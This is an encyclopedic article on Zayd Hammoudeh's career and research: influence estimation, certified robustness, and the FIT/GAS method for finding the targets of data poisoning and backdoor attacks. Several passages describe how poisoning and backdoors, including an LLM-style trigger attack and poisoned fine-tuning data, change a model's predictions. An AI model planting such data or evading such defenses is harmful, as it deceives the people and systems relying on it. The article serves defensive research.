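# Zayd Hammoudeh: career and research on training data influence, data poisoning and certified robustness

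## Education, career and research questions

Zayd Hammoudeh is a machine learning researcher who studies how training data shapes a model's predictions. In most of his papers, written with Daniel Lowd of the University of Oregon, he investigates which training data cause a given prediction, how a defender can find data that an attacker has planted, and when one can prove that a limited attack won't change a prediction. He came to the field after eleven years as a hardware engineer and finished his doctorate in 2023.

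### From hardware to computer science

According to his December 2023 CV, Hammoudeh took a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer engineering together at Drexel University, finishing both in 2006. His thesis was on a chip architecture that runs parallel programs using less energy. In July 2006 he joined Teradyne, which makes chip-testing equipment, and worked on high-power semiconductors. In November 2011 he moved to the chip company Integrated Device Technology, where he designed wireless power receivers and transmitters for mobile devices until September 2017.

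He began changing fields while still in that job. From 2014 to 2016 he studied for a master's in computer science at San José State University. For his thesis, under Chris Pollett, he wrote a program that solves jigsaw puzzles with square pieces, even when the pieces of several puzzles are mixed together. He then spent a year as a postgraduate researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, working on algorithms for counting and sampling the solutions of hard problems.

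During his year at Santa Cruz, Hammoudeh worked on a prize-winning paper about Boolean formulas, which are sets of conditions on variables that can each be 0 or 1. A satisfying assignment, or solution, is a choice of values that meets every condition. Engineers who test chip designs write the rules for legal test inputs as such a formula, sometimes with hundreds of thousands of variables. They then need many random solutions so that their tests cover different parts of the design. The leading tool at the time, UniGen2, used hashing to split the solutions into groups of roughly equal size, then picked a group and a solution within it. This method gives each solution only an approximately equal chance of being picked, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of samples.

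*Fast Sampling of Perfectly Uniform Satisfying Assignments* (Achlioptas, Hammoudeh and Theodoropoulos, 2018) instead builds on sharpSAT, which counts solutions exactly by fixing one variable at a time and adding the counts of the two branches. These counts make fair sampling easy. If 30 solutions have a variable at 0 and 10 have it at 1, a sampler that chooses 0 three times in four gives each of the 40 solutions the same chance.

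Drawing thousands of samples that way, one at a time, would be slow, so they added reservoir sampling. The program holds a fixed number *s* of provisional samples. Whenever the count reaches a new batch of solutions, the program replaces some of them with members of the batch. It draws the number of replacements from a binomial distribution with *s* trials and a success probability equal to the batch's share of all solutions counted so far. At the end, the reservoir holds a perfectly uniform sample, and the program never has to store the full list of solutions.

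Their sampler, SPUR, was faster than UniGen2 on 371 of 373 benchmark formulas, with a geometric mean speedup of more than 400 times. SPUR depends on it being feasible to count a formula's solutions. On one of the exceptions, a formula called Pollard, it took about twice as long as UniGen2, and on 72 further formulas both programs ran out of time. The paper won the Best Student Paper Award at SAT 2018, a conference on satisfiability.

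### Oregon and adversarial machine learning

In September 2018 Hammoudeh moved to the University of Oregon, where Lowd became his doctoral adviser. Lowd specializes in adversarial machine learning. The university gives the example of spam and fraud detection, where good models are hard to build "because people will always be working to trick them". Lowd has worked on such problems since 2004, when he devised simple attacks on spam filters as an intern at Microsoft Research.

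Each email in a spam filter's training data, together with its label ("spam" or "legitimate"), is one *training example*. During training, the filter assigns each email a probability of being spam, and the *loss* measures how wrong that probability is. Under the common logarithmic loss, a spam email that the filter rates at 90% spam has a loss of about 0.1, and one that it rates at 10% has a loss of about 2.3. The *gradient* is a vector that gives the rate at which the loss on an example changes with each of the filter's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes many small steps against the gradient, so every email affects the parameters, some much more than others. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) surveys methods for measuring how much each example affects the trained model.

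Now suppose a fraudster wants a fake invoice to reach people's inboxes. He opens a few hundred accounts with the mail provider and marks messages similar to the invoice as legitimate. The provider retrains its filter on users' marks, and the filter then lets the invoice through unaltered. This is *data poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to change predictions on unaltered inputs. The invoice is the *target*, the test input whose prediction he wants to change.

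In a *backdoor attack*, the fraudster would plant emails that contain an odd phrase, called the trigger, and are again marked as legitimate. He would later add the phrase to any spam he likes. In an *evasion attack*, he leaves the training data alone and rewords his message, perhaps padding it with harmless words, until the finished filter mistakes it for legitimate email.

*Certified robustness* is a proof that a given prediction stays the same under any attack up to a stated size, such as changes to at most ten training emails. The proof covers only that prediction, which may still be wrong.

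### Learning when the labeled examples are out of date

Hammoudeh's first major paper with Lowd dealt with an opponent who doesn't plant anything but keeps changing. Suppose a provider has a collection of known spam and a large heap of unsorted mail, with no reliable collection of legitimate mail. Training a filter on this is called positive-unlabeled learning, spam being the "positive" class. It works by subtraction. Let π be the share of spam in the heap. For any label the filter might give, the average loss over the heap, *R*ᵤ, is a mixture of the average loss over spam, *R*ₚ, and over legitimate mail, *R*ₙ, so that

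(1 − π) *R*ₙ = *R*ᵤ − π *R*ₚ.

Both terms on the right can be estimated from the available data, so the provider learns how the filter performs on legitimate mail without any labeled examples of it. But the subtraction is valid only if the known spam resembles the spam in the unlabeled mail, and spammers deliberately change their messages so that this year's spam doesn't resemble last year's collection.

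In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) showed that learning is still possible from two unsorted sets of mail, one old and one new, even if the spam changes completely between them, as long as legitimate mail looks the same in both. Their two-step method first uses the old spam and the old unsorted set to estimate the probability that each message in that set is legitimate. Weighted by these probabilities, the old set serves as a stand-in for a collection of legitimate mail. The second step subtracts the legitimate mail, as represented by this stand-in, from the new set to identify the new spam.

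They also gave a one-step version, which nests one subtraction inside the other. With limited data, a subtraction can give a negative estimate of the loss, even though the true loss can't be negative. They took the absolute value of the result, so that training pushes the model away from such estimates. All of the methods need the share of positives in each unlabeled dataset, which they treated as known, though it can be estimated.

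They trained on a collection of real email from 2005 and tested on one from 2007. When both collections had the same share of spam, their best method misclassified 25.1% of the email, compared with 34.6% for the strongest earlier method designed for shifting data and 40.5% for ordinary positive-unlabeled learning. That error rate is still too high for a practical mail filter, and a classifier given labels for the 2007 email misclassified only 0.6%.

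The test was hard because the legitimate mail had changed too. The older collection relied on emails from the company Enron, while the newer one came mostly from a university server. Where the assumption held, the method did far better. In a test on images of handwritten digits, with entirely different digits as the old and new positives, its error was 3.1%, against 17.1% for the same earlier method. But the method is worth using only if there is reason to think the positives have shifted, because when nothing had shifted, ordinary positive-unlabeled learning did better (5.5% error on the digits, against 10.0% at best).

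### The dissertation

Hammoudeh first studied changing opponents, then opponents who tamper with the training data. Oregon awarded him a doctorate in December 2023. Lowd chaired the committee, with Thien Nguyen and Humphrey Shi as core members and Luca Mazzucato as institutional representative.

In *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Hammoudeh (2023) motivates his work by arguing that machine learning increasingly contributes to decisions that affect human safety, yet people often cannot tell what led a model, especially a neural network, to a given prediction. He adds that neural networks tend to learn shortcuts, spurious patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. He expects society to bear the consequences "when (not if) today's brittle models fail".

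Most such faults arise without an attacker. Unusual examples, noisy measurements and wrong labels can all teach a model something false. Hammoudeh studies attackers because, he argues, they look for the worst possible change to the data, and a model that withstands the worst change also withstands milder ones. This argument holds only for changes up to the size the guarantee covers. A guarantee against ten altered examples also covers ten accidental labeling errors, but not a thousand.

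He also had a more practical reason. In a survey he cites, companies and government bodies ranked poisoning first among their security worries about machine learning, and backdoors third. Most existing defenses were empirical, meaning they relied on observed traits of known attacks. An attacker who knew of such a defense could often get around it easily.

The dissertation offers three defenses, two of them certified. One certified defense extends existing proofs for classifiers to regression, where a model predicts a number such as a house price. The other gives guarantees against an attacker who controls an unknown subset of the input features in the training data, the test input or both. The third defense, which Hammoudeh calls forensic, identifies the target of a poisoning or backdoor attack while removing the planted data, so that people can also act against the attacker by means outside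 the software. He considers certified and forensic defenses complementary and suggests deploying them together.

### Publications and later work

The table gives his main papers, following his CV and dblp's *Zayd Hammoudeh*, an author page in a computer science bibliography.

| Year | Paper | Venue | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Clustering-Based, Fully Automated Mixed-Bag Jigsaw Puzzle Solving | CAIP | Chris Pollett |
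| 2018 | Fast Sampling of Perfectly Uniform Satisfying Assignments | SAT | Dimitris Achlioptas, Panos Theodoropoulos |
| 2020 | Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift | NeurIPS | Daniel Lowd |
| 2020 | On the Practicality of Learning Models for Network Telemetry | TMA | Soheil Jamshidi, Ramakrishnan Durairajan, Daniel Lowd, Reza Rejaie, Walter Willinger |
| 2021 | What Models Know About Their Attackers | BlackboxNLP | Zhouhang Xie, Jonathan Brophy, Daniel Lowd, Sameer Singh and five others |
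| 2022 | Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation | CCS | Daniel Lowd |
| 2023 | Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks | SaTML | Daniel Lowd |
| 2023 | Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees | Journal of Machine Learning Research | Jonathan Brophy, Daniel Lowd |
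| 2023 | Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries | Findings of EMNLP | Wencong You, Daniel Lowd |
| 2024 | Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Attacks | AAAI | Daniel Lowd |
| 2024 (online 2023) | Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation | Machine Learning | Daniel Lowd |

The bibliography also has a second SAT 2018 paper with the same co-authors, *Fast and Flexible Probabilistic Model Counting*, which his CV omits.

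Two of the papers look at attacks on language-processing systems. The 2021 paper uses classifiers to try to infer from an altered text which words the attacker changed, by what method, and with how much access to the model. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents a backdoor attack in which a language model rewrites texts in a distinctive style that serves as the trigger. The planted examples keep their correct labels, so checking the training data for labeling errors would not reveal them. The paper also proposes a baseline defense that adds "antidote" examples to the training data.

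In October 2023 Hammoudeh joined Qualtrics, a survey software company, as an ML Applied Scientist. His CV describes the work as automating customer journeys, generating the text of survey questions and validating users' responses. This is his last job on record. His author page on ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists no publications after 2024.

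## How to measure the influence of a training example

Finding planted data requires a way to measure how much a given training example contributed to a given prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd compare seven main methods in their survey. The methods differ in accuracy and in how much computation they need. They also define influence differently, so two methods can give different results for the same example without either being wrong.

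### Methods that retrain the model

The most direct method is to remove the example, train again and see what changes. *Leave-one-out influence* is the loss on a test example after training without the removed example, minus the loss after training on the full dataset. Suppose a mail filter's loss on a test email is 0.20, and rises to 0.50 after retraining without one particular training email. That training email has an influence of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Influence is positive if the training example helped the prediction and negative if it hurt.

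The idea comes from statistics, where researchers used it to find outliers that distort a regression line. It works for any kind of model, and a layperson can understand it. But it is badly misleading when training examples duplicate each other. Suppose the training data contain two identical copies of the helpful email, and either copy alone is enough to bring the loss down from 0.50 to 0.20. Each copy has an influence of zero, because removing it leaves the other in place, yet removing both would raise the loss by 0.30. In *Training-Set Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a talk on the survey, Hammoudeh (2022) made the general point that deleting a one-of-a-kind example has a larger effect than deleting an example with 1,000 copies.

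The *Shapley value* handles duplicates better. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players according to what each adds to every possible team. With training examples as the players, the influence of an example *z* is

(1/*n*) Σ [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D* + *z*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*D*|).

Here *n* is the number of training examples, the sum runs over every subset *D* of the other examples, and *L*(*D*) is the test loss of a model trained on *D*. Dividing by C(*n* − 1, |*D*|), the number of subsets of the same size as *D*, gives every size equal weight. Equivalently, an example's score is the average drop in loss when it is added, taken over all the orders in which the examples could be added. Whichever copy of the helpful email is added first lowers the loss by 0.30, and the other doesn't change it. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.15.

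Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a model for every subset of the data, which is more than a million models for 20 examples. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou adapted the Shapley value to training examples and estimated it by sampling random orderings of them. For *n* examples, they usually needed about *n* orderings, with up to *n* models trained for each, which is still far too many for a large network.

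*Downsampling*, which Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang proposed in 2020, takes much less computation than leave-one-out. They train models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compare the average test loss of the models that saw an example with that of the models that didn't. Every model helps estimate the influence of every example. For an image dataset with 50,000 training examples, they trained 4,000 models, whereas leave-one-out would have required 50,001. Each of the two identical emails would score about 0.09, since the other copy is missing from roughly 30% of the subsets.

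Averaging over many models also reduces the effect of randomness in training. Two networks trained on the same data can give different predictions because their initial parameters and the order of their training examples are random. With a single pair of models, one can't tell whether the loss changed because an example was missing or because of this randomness.

### Methods that use gradients

Training a large model even twice may take too much computation. But when a model learns by gradient descent, a training example can affect it only through the example's gradients, so it should be possible to estimate influence from those gradients without retraining. Two of the survey's methods, influence functions and representer point, use only the finished model, while TracIn and HyDRA use parameters saved during training. Hammoudeh compared using only the finished model to trying to understand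 a novel by reading only its ending.

*Influence functions*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to machine learning in 2017, estimate leave-one-out influence. They start from a smaller change than deletion: how would the best parameters shift if the example counted very slightly less in training? Extrapolating from that to full removal gives

influence ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(train),

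where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss on the test or training example. *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the curve is shallow, a small push moves the lowest point a long way, and for this reason the formula uses the inverse. The product of *H*⁻¹ and the training gradient, divided by *n*, is the estimated shift in the parameters, and the test gradient converts that shift into a change in test loss.

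When a model with one parameter is fitted by squared error to ten numbers whose average is 5, its best parameter is 5. If one of the numbers is 14, removing it lowers the best parameter to 4, a shift of 1. The influence function gives a shift of 0.9 because it extrapolates in a straight line. This error shrinks as the dataset grows.

Neural networks pose a more serious problem. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, which means it has at most one lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Deep networks generally meet neither condition, and *H* may not have a usable inverse. Koh and Liang add a small constant to its diagonal, but the user has to choose the constant, often with no true answer to check against, and the calculation can diverge if the constant is too small. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that critics had been testing influence functions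 against the wrong quantity. In their experiments, the estimates accurately predicted the effect of removing an example while trying to keep the model's predictions close to what they were.

The *representer point* method treats everything before a network's last layer as fixed. If training has fully converged and includes a penalty on large parameters, the last layer's parameters are a weighted sum of the training examples' features. Each prediction is then a sum of contributions, one per training example. A training example's contribution is the similarity between its features and the test example's, multiplied by a weight that is larger when the model fits the training example poorly. The method is very fast, but it misses effects that appear only in earlier layers.

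*TracIn*, by Garima Pruthi and colleagues (2020), does not involve removing anything. It follows the test loss through training. If every training step used one example, one could credit each change in test loss to the example used at that step. Should the test loss fall from 0.70 to 0.20 in the course of training, the credits would add up to exactly 0.50. Since real training uses batches of examples, Pruthi and colleagues approximate each example's share from gradients at a selection of saved checkpoints:

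influence ≈ Σₜ ηₜ ∇*L*(train; θₜ) · ∇*L*(test; θₜ).

Here θₜ are the parameters at checkpoint *t*, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that reduces the loss on the training example also reduces the test loss. The formula doesn't require a Hessian, convexity or finished training, but it leaves out momentum and adaptive step sizes, which most practitioners use to speed up training. It always gives identical examples the same score, while the version that follows the actual batches can give them scores that differ by orders of magnitude only because they were in different batches.

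*HyDRA* estimates leave-one-out influence without requiring convexity, by calculating how slightly increasing an example's weight would have changed the parameters at every training step. Its fast version is very similar to TracIn, but it uses the test gradient only from the end of training.

All four methods multiply gradients or closely related quantities, so they tend to underestimate the influence of examples that the model already fits well. Hammoudeh and Lowd correct this bias in their work on finding an attack's target.

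The table gives the survey's cost estimates, with *n* training examples, *p* parameters, *T* training steps and *K* downsampled models.

| Method | Cost for the first test example | Cost for each further one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *nT* | *n* | Duplicates; chance differences between training runs |
| Downsampling | *KT* | *K* | Often still thousands of models to train |
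| Shapley value | 2ⁿ*T* | 2ⁿ | Exact calculation impossible for realistic datasets |
| Influence functions | *np* | *np* | Unreliable for deep networks |
| Representer point | *n* | *n* | Blind to effects outside the last layer |
| TracIn | *npT* | *npT* | Slow for many test examples; ignores momentum |
| HyDRA | *npT* | *np* | Up to *np* numbers in memory |

These figures can be misleading because Hammoudeh and Lowd count a training step as one unit for the retraining methods, whatever the size of the model, but include the number of parameters for most of the gradient methods. This makes TracIn look slower than leave-one-out, although in practice it is not. Comparing the two time columns is more useful. Retraining takes a lot of computation at the start, but anyone who keeps the trained models can analyze further predictions quickly. Influence functions need a new calculation for every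 test example, which sometimes takes several hours, so retraining can take less time overall for someone with many predictions to explain.

### A test on decision trees

Researchers had developed most of these methods for neural networks. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022), Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd extended two of them to gradient-boosted decision trees, which often do better than neural networks on tables of data, such as bank or hospital records. Each tree uses a series of questions to sort an example into a "leaf", which holds a number. The model's prediction is the sum of these numbers over all the trees, and training adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining error.

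Their version of TracIn, BoostIn, treats each added tree as a training step. Wherever a training example and the test example land in the same leaf, BoostIn estimates how the training example changed the leaf's value and how that changed the test loss. Their version of the representer-point method, TREX, measures the similarity of two examples by the leaves they share.

They compared eight methods on 22 datasets, using four software libraries and five tests. In two tests, they removed or relabeled up to 2% of the training data, starting with the examples a method ranked as most influential on a single prediction, then retrained the model and measured how much the loss rose. In the other three, they ranked examples by their influence on a whole set of predictions, then removed up to half of the data, randomized labels, or looked for labels they had deliberately corrupted.

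LeafRefit was the best method for single predictions. It recalculates the numbers in the leaves without the example but keeps each tree's questions, and it was fast enough only for the 13 smaller datasets. BoostIn was nearly as good when examples were removed, but weaker when they were relabeled. In all three tests on sets of predictions, it was best or joint best. It ran more than 10,000 times faster than the existing adaptation of influence functions, which was slower than retraining.

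Leave-one-out, supposedly the gold standard, did only slightly better than random choice at picking a group of examples whose removal would raise the loss on a single prediction. It found the single most influential example, as it must by definition, but on average, removing its top two examples raised the loss less than removing the top one alone. Brophy and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the trees: deleting one example can change how a tree splits the data, and the combined effect of several such changes isn't the sum of their separate effects. LeafRefit, which differs from leave-one-out only in ignoring these changes, chose much better groups. Even when the researchers recalculated the scores after each deletion, BoostIn and LeafRefit overtook leave-one-out as the group grew.

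The result is good evidence against using leave-one-out scores to pick groups of training examples in tree models. It's weaker evidence about which examples matter most as a group, since every method in the comparison ranked examples individually and nobody knows the best group.

### What Hammoudeh and Lowd asked for, and later work

In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that research should turn from single examples to groups. They think most predictions of large models depend moderately on many examples working together, so a score for one example explains little. Even the Shapley value has this problem. If the training set held 1,000 copies of the helpful email, each would score 0.0003.

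*f-INE*, a method that Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, scores groups of examples as well as single ones and accounts for randomness in training. It tests whether deleting a group and retraining would change the test loss by more than expected from that randomness alone. The more easily a statistical test can tell models trained with the group from models trained without it, the greater the group's influence. To avoid repeated training, the method uses the steps of a single run, comparing gradients from batches that include the group with gradients from batches that don't.

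f-INE scored 0.938 for agreement between runs with different random seeds, where 1 is perfect agreement. Influence functions scored 0.567, TracIn 0.564 and TRAK, a newer gradient method, 0.736. These scores don't measure accuracy, since a method could give the same wrong answer every time. But Panda and colleagues also planted harmful instructions in the data used to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and f-INE found more of them than an existing method did.

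An example's influence also varies during a training run. Networks learn in stages, and an example that helps a prediction at one stage can hurt it at another. A single TracIn score adds these effects together, so they may cancel out. Hammoudeh and Lowd don't mention this problem in their survey's future directions, but they note elsewhere in it that TracIn can show when in training an example matters most.

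They also wanted estimates at least ten times faster, and suggested analyzing a small substitute model instead of the real one, as long as someone tested the substitute for blind spots. In *IF-GUIDE*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Coalson, Bae and colleagues did roughly this to find the training text that makes language models produce toxic output. Scoring a billion tokens (words or parts of words) with a one-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. With a 160-million-parameter model and some other shortcuts, it took 7.5 hours, and the scores were still useful for training larger models.

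Standard influence functions had failed at this task. When Coalson and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of training documents and retrained, toxicity fell by at most a tenth. Removing half the documents cut it by a third but made the model noticeably less fluent. They reduced toxicity much more by scoring individual tokens, subtracting each token's influence on harmless text, and penalizing the model during training for predicting the highest-scoring tokens. On a benchmark that scores the most toxic of 25 responses to each prompt, their smallest model's score fell from 0.557 to 0.101. Part of that drop is due to the penalty rather than the quality of the influence scores.

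Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that standard methods struggle with language because they favor training texts that share words with the test text, whether or not those texts caused the behavior. Their method instead measures a text's influence on a direction inside the model that represents a concept, such as malice. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Fine-tuning on the full dataset gave a score of about 1% for "evil" responses, while fine-tuning on a small subset chosen for its influence gave about 10%. Approximations of the method ran over 20 times faster and often worked as well, but they got worse when the training texts differed greatly from the test texts, the sort of weakness Hammoudeh and Lowd had warned about.

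Hammoudeh and Lowd are harshest about how researchers test influence methods. Many papers show a test image beside the training images that a method ranks highest, so that readers can see the resemblance. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this practice "unscientific". They also doubt that finding deliberately mislabeled examples says much about real uses, and they list their own decision-tree study among the papers that rely on such experiments. In that study, checking the examples with the highest loss found corrupted labels about as well as BoostIn did, which supports their doubt.

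The recent work on language models does better here, because it checks whether changing the training data changes the model's behavior. Such checks require a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, validating the influence estimates by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Researchers also disagree on the right test. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for judging methods by how useful they are for choosing training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd see the variety of methods as a strength, since different uses call for different methods. But *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that this variety could let someone acting in bad faith pick whichever method supports their claim.

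Their request for certified estimates, which have a guaranteed limit on the error, has seen the least progress. Panda and colleagues prove some mathematical properties of their definition of influence, but they, Coalson and colleagues, and Kowal and colleagues all rely on experiments for evidence that their estimates are good. An investigator can therefore use influence scores to find suspicious training data, but not to prove that the rest of the data is harmless.

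## Finding the target of a poisoning attack

Influence scores explain one prediction at a time, but a defender often doesn't know which prediction to explain. The fraudster's fake invoice is one message among millions, and the filter classifies nearly all the others correctly. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) proposed a defense that looks for both the target and the training examples planted to change its prediction.

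Most defenses against poisoning change how the model trains, which may stop the attack but reveals little about the attacker. Knowing which message the fraudster wanted to get through can help investigators identify him and stop him outside the software, for example through the companies that process his payments.

### Why influence scores miss planted data

If a defender already knows the target, the planted examples should come out as the most influential ones for that prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that with the usual gradient methods they often don't. The gradient of the loss on a training example is a product of two factors:

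∇*L* = (∂*L*/∂*a*) · (∂*a*/∂θ),

where *a* is the model's raw output and θ stands for its parameters. The first factor measures how much the loss would change if the output changed. For a spam filter trained with the logarithmic loss, its size is the probability that the filter gives to the wrong label. This is 0.5 for an email the filter is unsure about, and 0.001 for one it labels correctly with 99.9% confidence. Other things being equal, the second email gets an influence score 500 times smaller, even if it is the reason the filter became so confident.

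Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They proved that, for models with one output, a lower loss always means a smaller first factor under common loss functions, including the logarithmic and squared losses. Models with several outputs generally, but not always, follow the same pattern.

Suppose a test example has the gradient (1, 0), and two training examples have the gradients (0.01, 0) and (3, 4). Taking the dot product of each with the test gradient, as TracIn does, gives 0.01 and 3, so the second example seems 300 times more influential. But the first gradient points in the same direction as the test gradient, and its product is small only because it is short. Scaling both training gradients to length 1 gives (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The products are then 1 and 0.6, so the first example ranks higher.

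This penalty affects planted examples because they work as a group. The filter learns the same thing from fifty similar emails with the same false label, so it soon fits them all almost perfectly. Their gradients then become tiny, and the emails mask one another much as duplicates do in leave-one-out influence.

The correction, *renormalization*, is to divide every gradient by its length. Hammoudeh and Lowd applied it to several estimators. The most successful version starts from TracInCP, the form of TracIn that scores every training example at every saved checkpoint. They named the result *gradient aggregated similarity*, or GAS. Apart from a constant factor, it is

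GAS = Σₜ ηₜ cos(∇*L*(train; θₜ), ∇*L*(test; θₜ)).

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The formula also removes the effect of the test gradient's length, which tends to be large early in training, before the model's prediction has stabilized. Without this step, a few early checkpoints could dominate the sum.

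Elnaz Barshan and colleagues proposed a related correction in 2020, but only for influence functions. It requires a calculation for each training example that can take hours, whereas GAS takes about as long as TracInCP.

To demonstrate the fault, Hammoudeh and Lowd built a deliberately easy test. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs and 150 images of handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". Networks trained on the photographs alone classified zeros almost at random. With the 150 images added, they always classified new zeros as airplanes. Those images were clearly responsible, so a good influence estimator should rank them first.

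They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every planted image ranks above every photograph. A random ranking would score about 0.015. The table gives averages over 30 trained networks.

| Estimator | Original AUPRC | Renormalized AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Representer point | 0.030 | 0.778 |
| Influence functions | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| TracIn, following the actual batches | 0.140 | 0.617 |
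| TracInCP | 0.309 | 0.977 (GAS) |

Renormalization helped every method, but influence functions still performed poorly. They use only the finished model, which already fits the zeros very well.

Ignoring the length of a gradient also discards information, as Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge, because examples with large gradients move the model more. A GAS score is therefore useful for ranking examples but doesn't estimate how much the loss would change if one were removed. To check the rankings on ordinary data, Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the training images ranked highest for a given test image and retrained the network 20 times. At every share of the data they tested, up to 30%, removing images by the renormalized rankings raised the error on the test image at least as much as removing them by the original rankings. This is stronger evidence than the test with zeros because it measures the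 effect of removal directly and involves no artificial outliers.

### From influence scores to a target

Using GAS requires first choosing a prediction to explain. To find the target, Hammoudeh and Lowd reasoned that an attacker who can plant only a few examples must make them very influential on it. An ordinary prediction depends weakly on many training examples and strongly on very few, while the target has unusually many strong influences. Their defense, FIT (framework for identifying targets), searches for predictions with this pattern.

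The defender first chooses the test inputs that seem worth checking and calculates the GAS score of every training example for each of them. FIT then converts each score *v* into an anomaly score,

σ = (*v* − median) / *Q*,

where *Q* measures how widely the scores for that input spread. To calculate *Q*, one takes the difference between every pair of scores, sorts the differences, picks the one about a quarter of the way up and multiplies it by roughly 2.22. For bell-shaped data this matches the standard deviation. The usual mean and standard deviation would be a bad choice here, because the planted examples would raise both and so make themselves look less unusual. The median and *Q* remain usable until about half the values are corrupt.

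FIT ranks the test inputs by their κth largest anomaly score, where κ is a small number that the defender sets. If κ is 10, one or two odd training emails aren't enough to put a message at the top of the list. Suppose an ordinary message and the fake invoice both have a median of 0 and a *Q* of 0.1. If the tenth largest influence is 0.3 for the ordinary message and 0.9 for the invoice, they score 3 and 9, and the invoice ranks first.

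The output is a ranking of inputs. No fixed score marks an input as a target, because normal scores differ between models and datasets, so someone still has to decide which of the top-ranked inputs to act on.

Once the defender has settled on a target, FIT deletes the training examples whose anomaly scores for that target exceed a cutoff and retrains the model. If the model still gives the target the attacker's label, FIT recalculates the influences, deletes more examples and retrains again. With other defenses that delete suspicious data, it is hard to decide how much to delete, but FIT stops when the model no longer mispredicts the target.

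This rule works only if the input really is a target. If the suspicious prediction was correct, deleting the planted data won't change it, and FIT will then delete clean data. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested whether an attacker could exploit this. When the analyzed image's true class matched the attacker's label, FIT removed between 28% and 51% of the clean data, and accuracy fell by 6 to 21 percentage points. They suggest capping deletions and having a person review any case that would exceed the cap.

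### Results on speech, images and text

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the defense on four published attacks. Two were backdoor attacks, one on recordings of spoken digits and one on photographs. The other two poisoned the training data to change the prediction on a particular input, one a short movie review and the other a photograph. The attacks planted only a small share of the examples, such as 50 among more than 67,000 for the reviews and 150 among 10,000 for the image backdoor.

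GAS ranked the planted examples well in all four cases, with average AUPRCs from 0.91 to nearly 1.00, compared with 0.32 to 0.64 for TracInCP. GAS worked better with checkpoints from throughout training, scoring 0.89 with all of them and 0.60 with only the last in one version of the image poisoning test.

FIT's ranking of possible targets was nearly perfect for the two backdoors and the movie reviews. For the image poisoning, its average score was above 0.8. That attack has only one target, so each trial's score is 1 divided by the target's rank. An average above 0.8 therefore means the target came first in more than 60% of trials.

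The next table shows what happened when they deleted data using GAS scores.

| Attack | Success before | Success after, on the analyzed target | Malicious data removed | Clean data removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 0% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 90.5% | 0% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 97.9% | 0% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
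| Image poisoning | 77.9% | 0% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

FIT keeps deleting data until the attack on the analyzed target fails, so a success rate of 0% was guaranteed, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out. The achievement is how little clean data they had to delete. An earlier defense designed for this image poisoning attack removed 4.3% of the clean data on average, over 100 times more than FIT.

Backdoors allow a better test, because the same trigger works on many inputs. After Hammoudeh and Lowd cleaned the data using a single target, the speech backdoor's success rate across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%, although the stopping rule did not guarantee this.

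The deletion tests all started from a real target, picked at random, so the results don't include the harm from false alarms. A provider that checked thousands of harmless messages would probably find some of them near the top of the list, and acting on one could do the kind of damage described above.

### Limits and running time

Hammoudeh and Lowd name three situations in which the defense may fail. An attack with fewer than κ planted examples is hard to detect, though it can succeed only against a target that is easy to influence. If the attacker controls a large share of the data, perhaps 10%, the planted examples are too common to stand out. The defense also has nothing unusual to detect if the planted examples change the prediction without appearing more influential than clean data.

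The most worrying possibility is that an attacker who knows about the defense will design an attack to evade it. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this with the image poisoning attack, on which their method had done worst. The AUPRC fell from 0.73 to 0.68 for ranking the planted images and from 0.86 to 0.78 for ranking the target. The defense still worked, at least against this attacker. But limited memory forced them to run a smaller version of the attack, and someone with better hardware or a different approach might weaken the defense further.

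FIT is thus an empirical defense, and Hammoudeh and Lowd leave open whether target identification can be combined with a mathematical guarantee.

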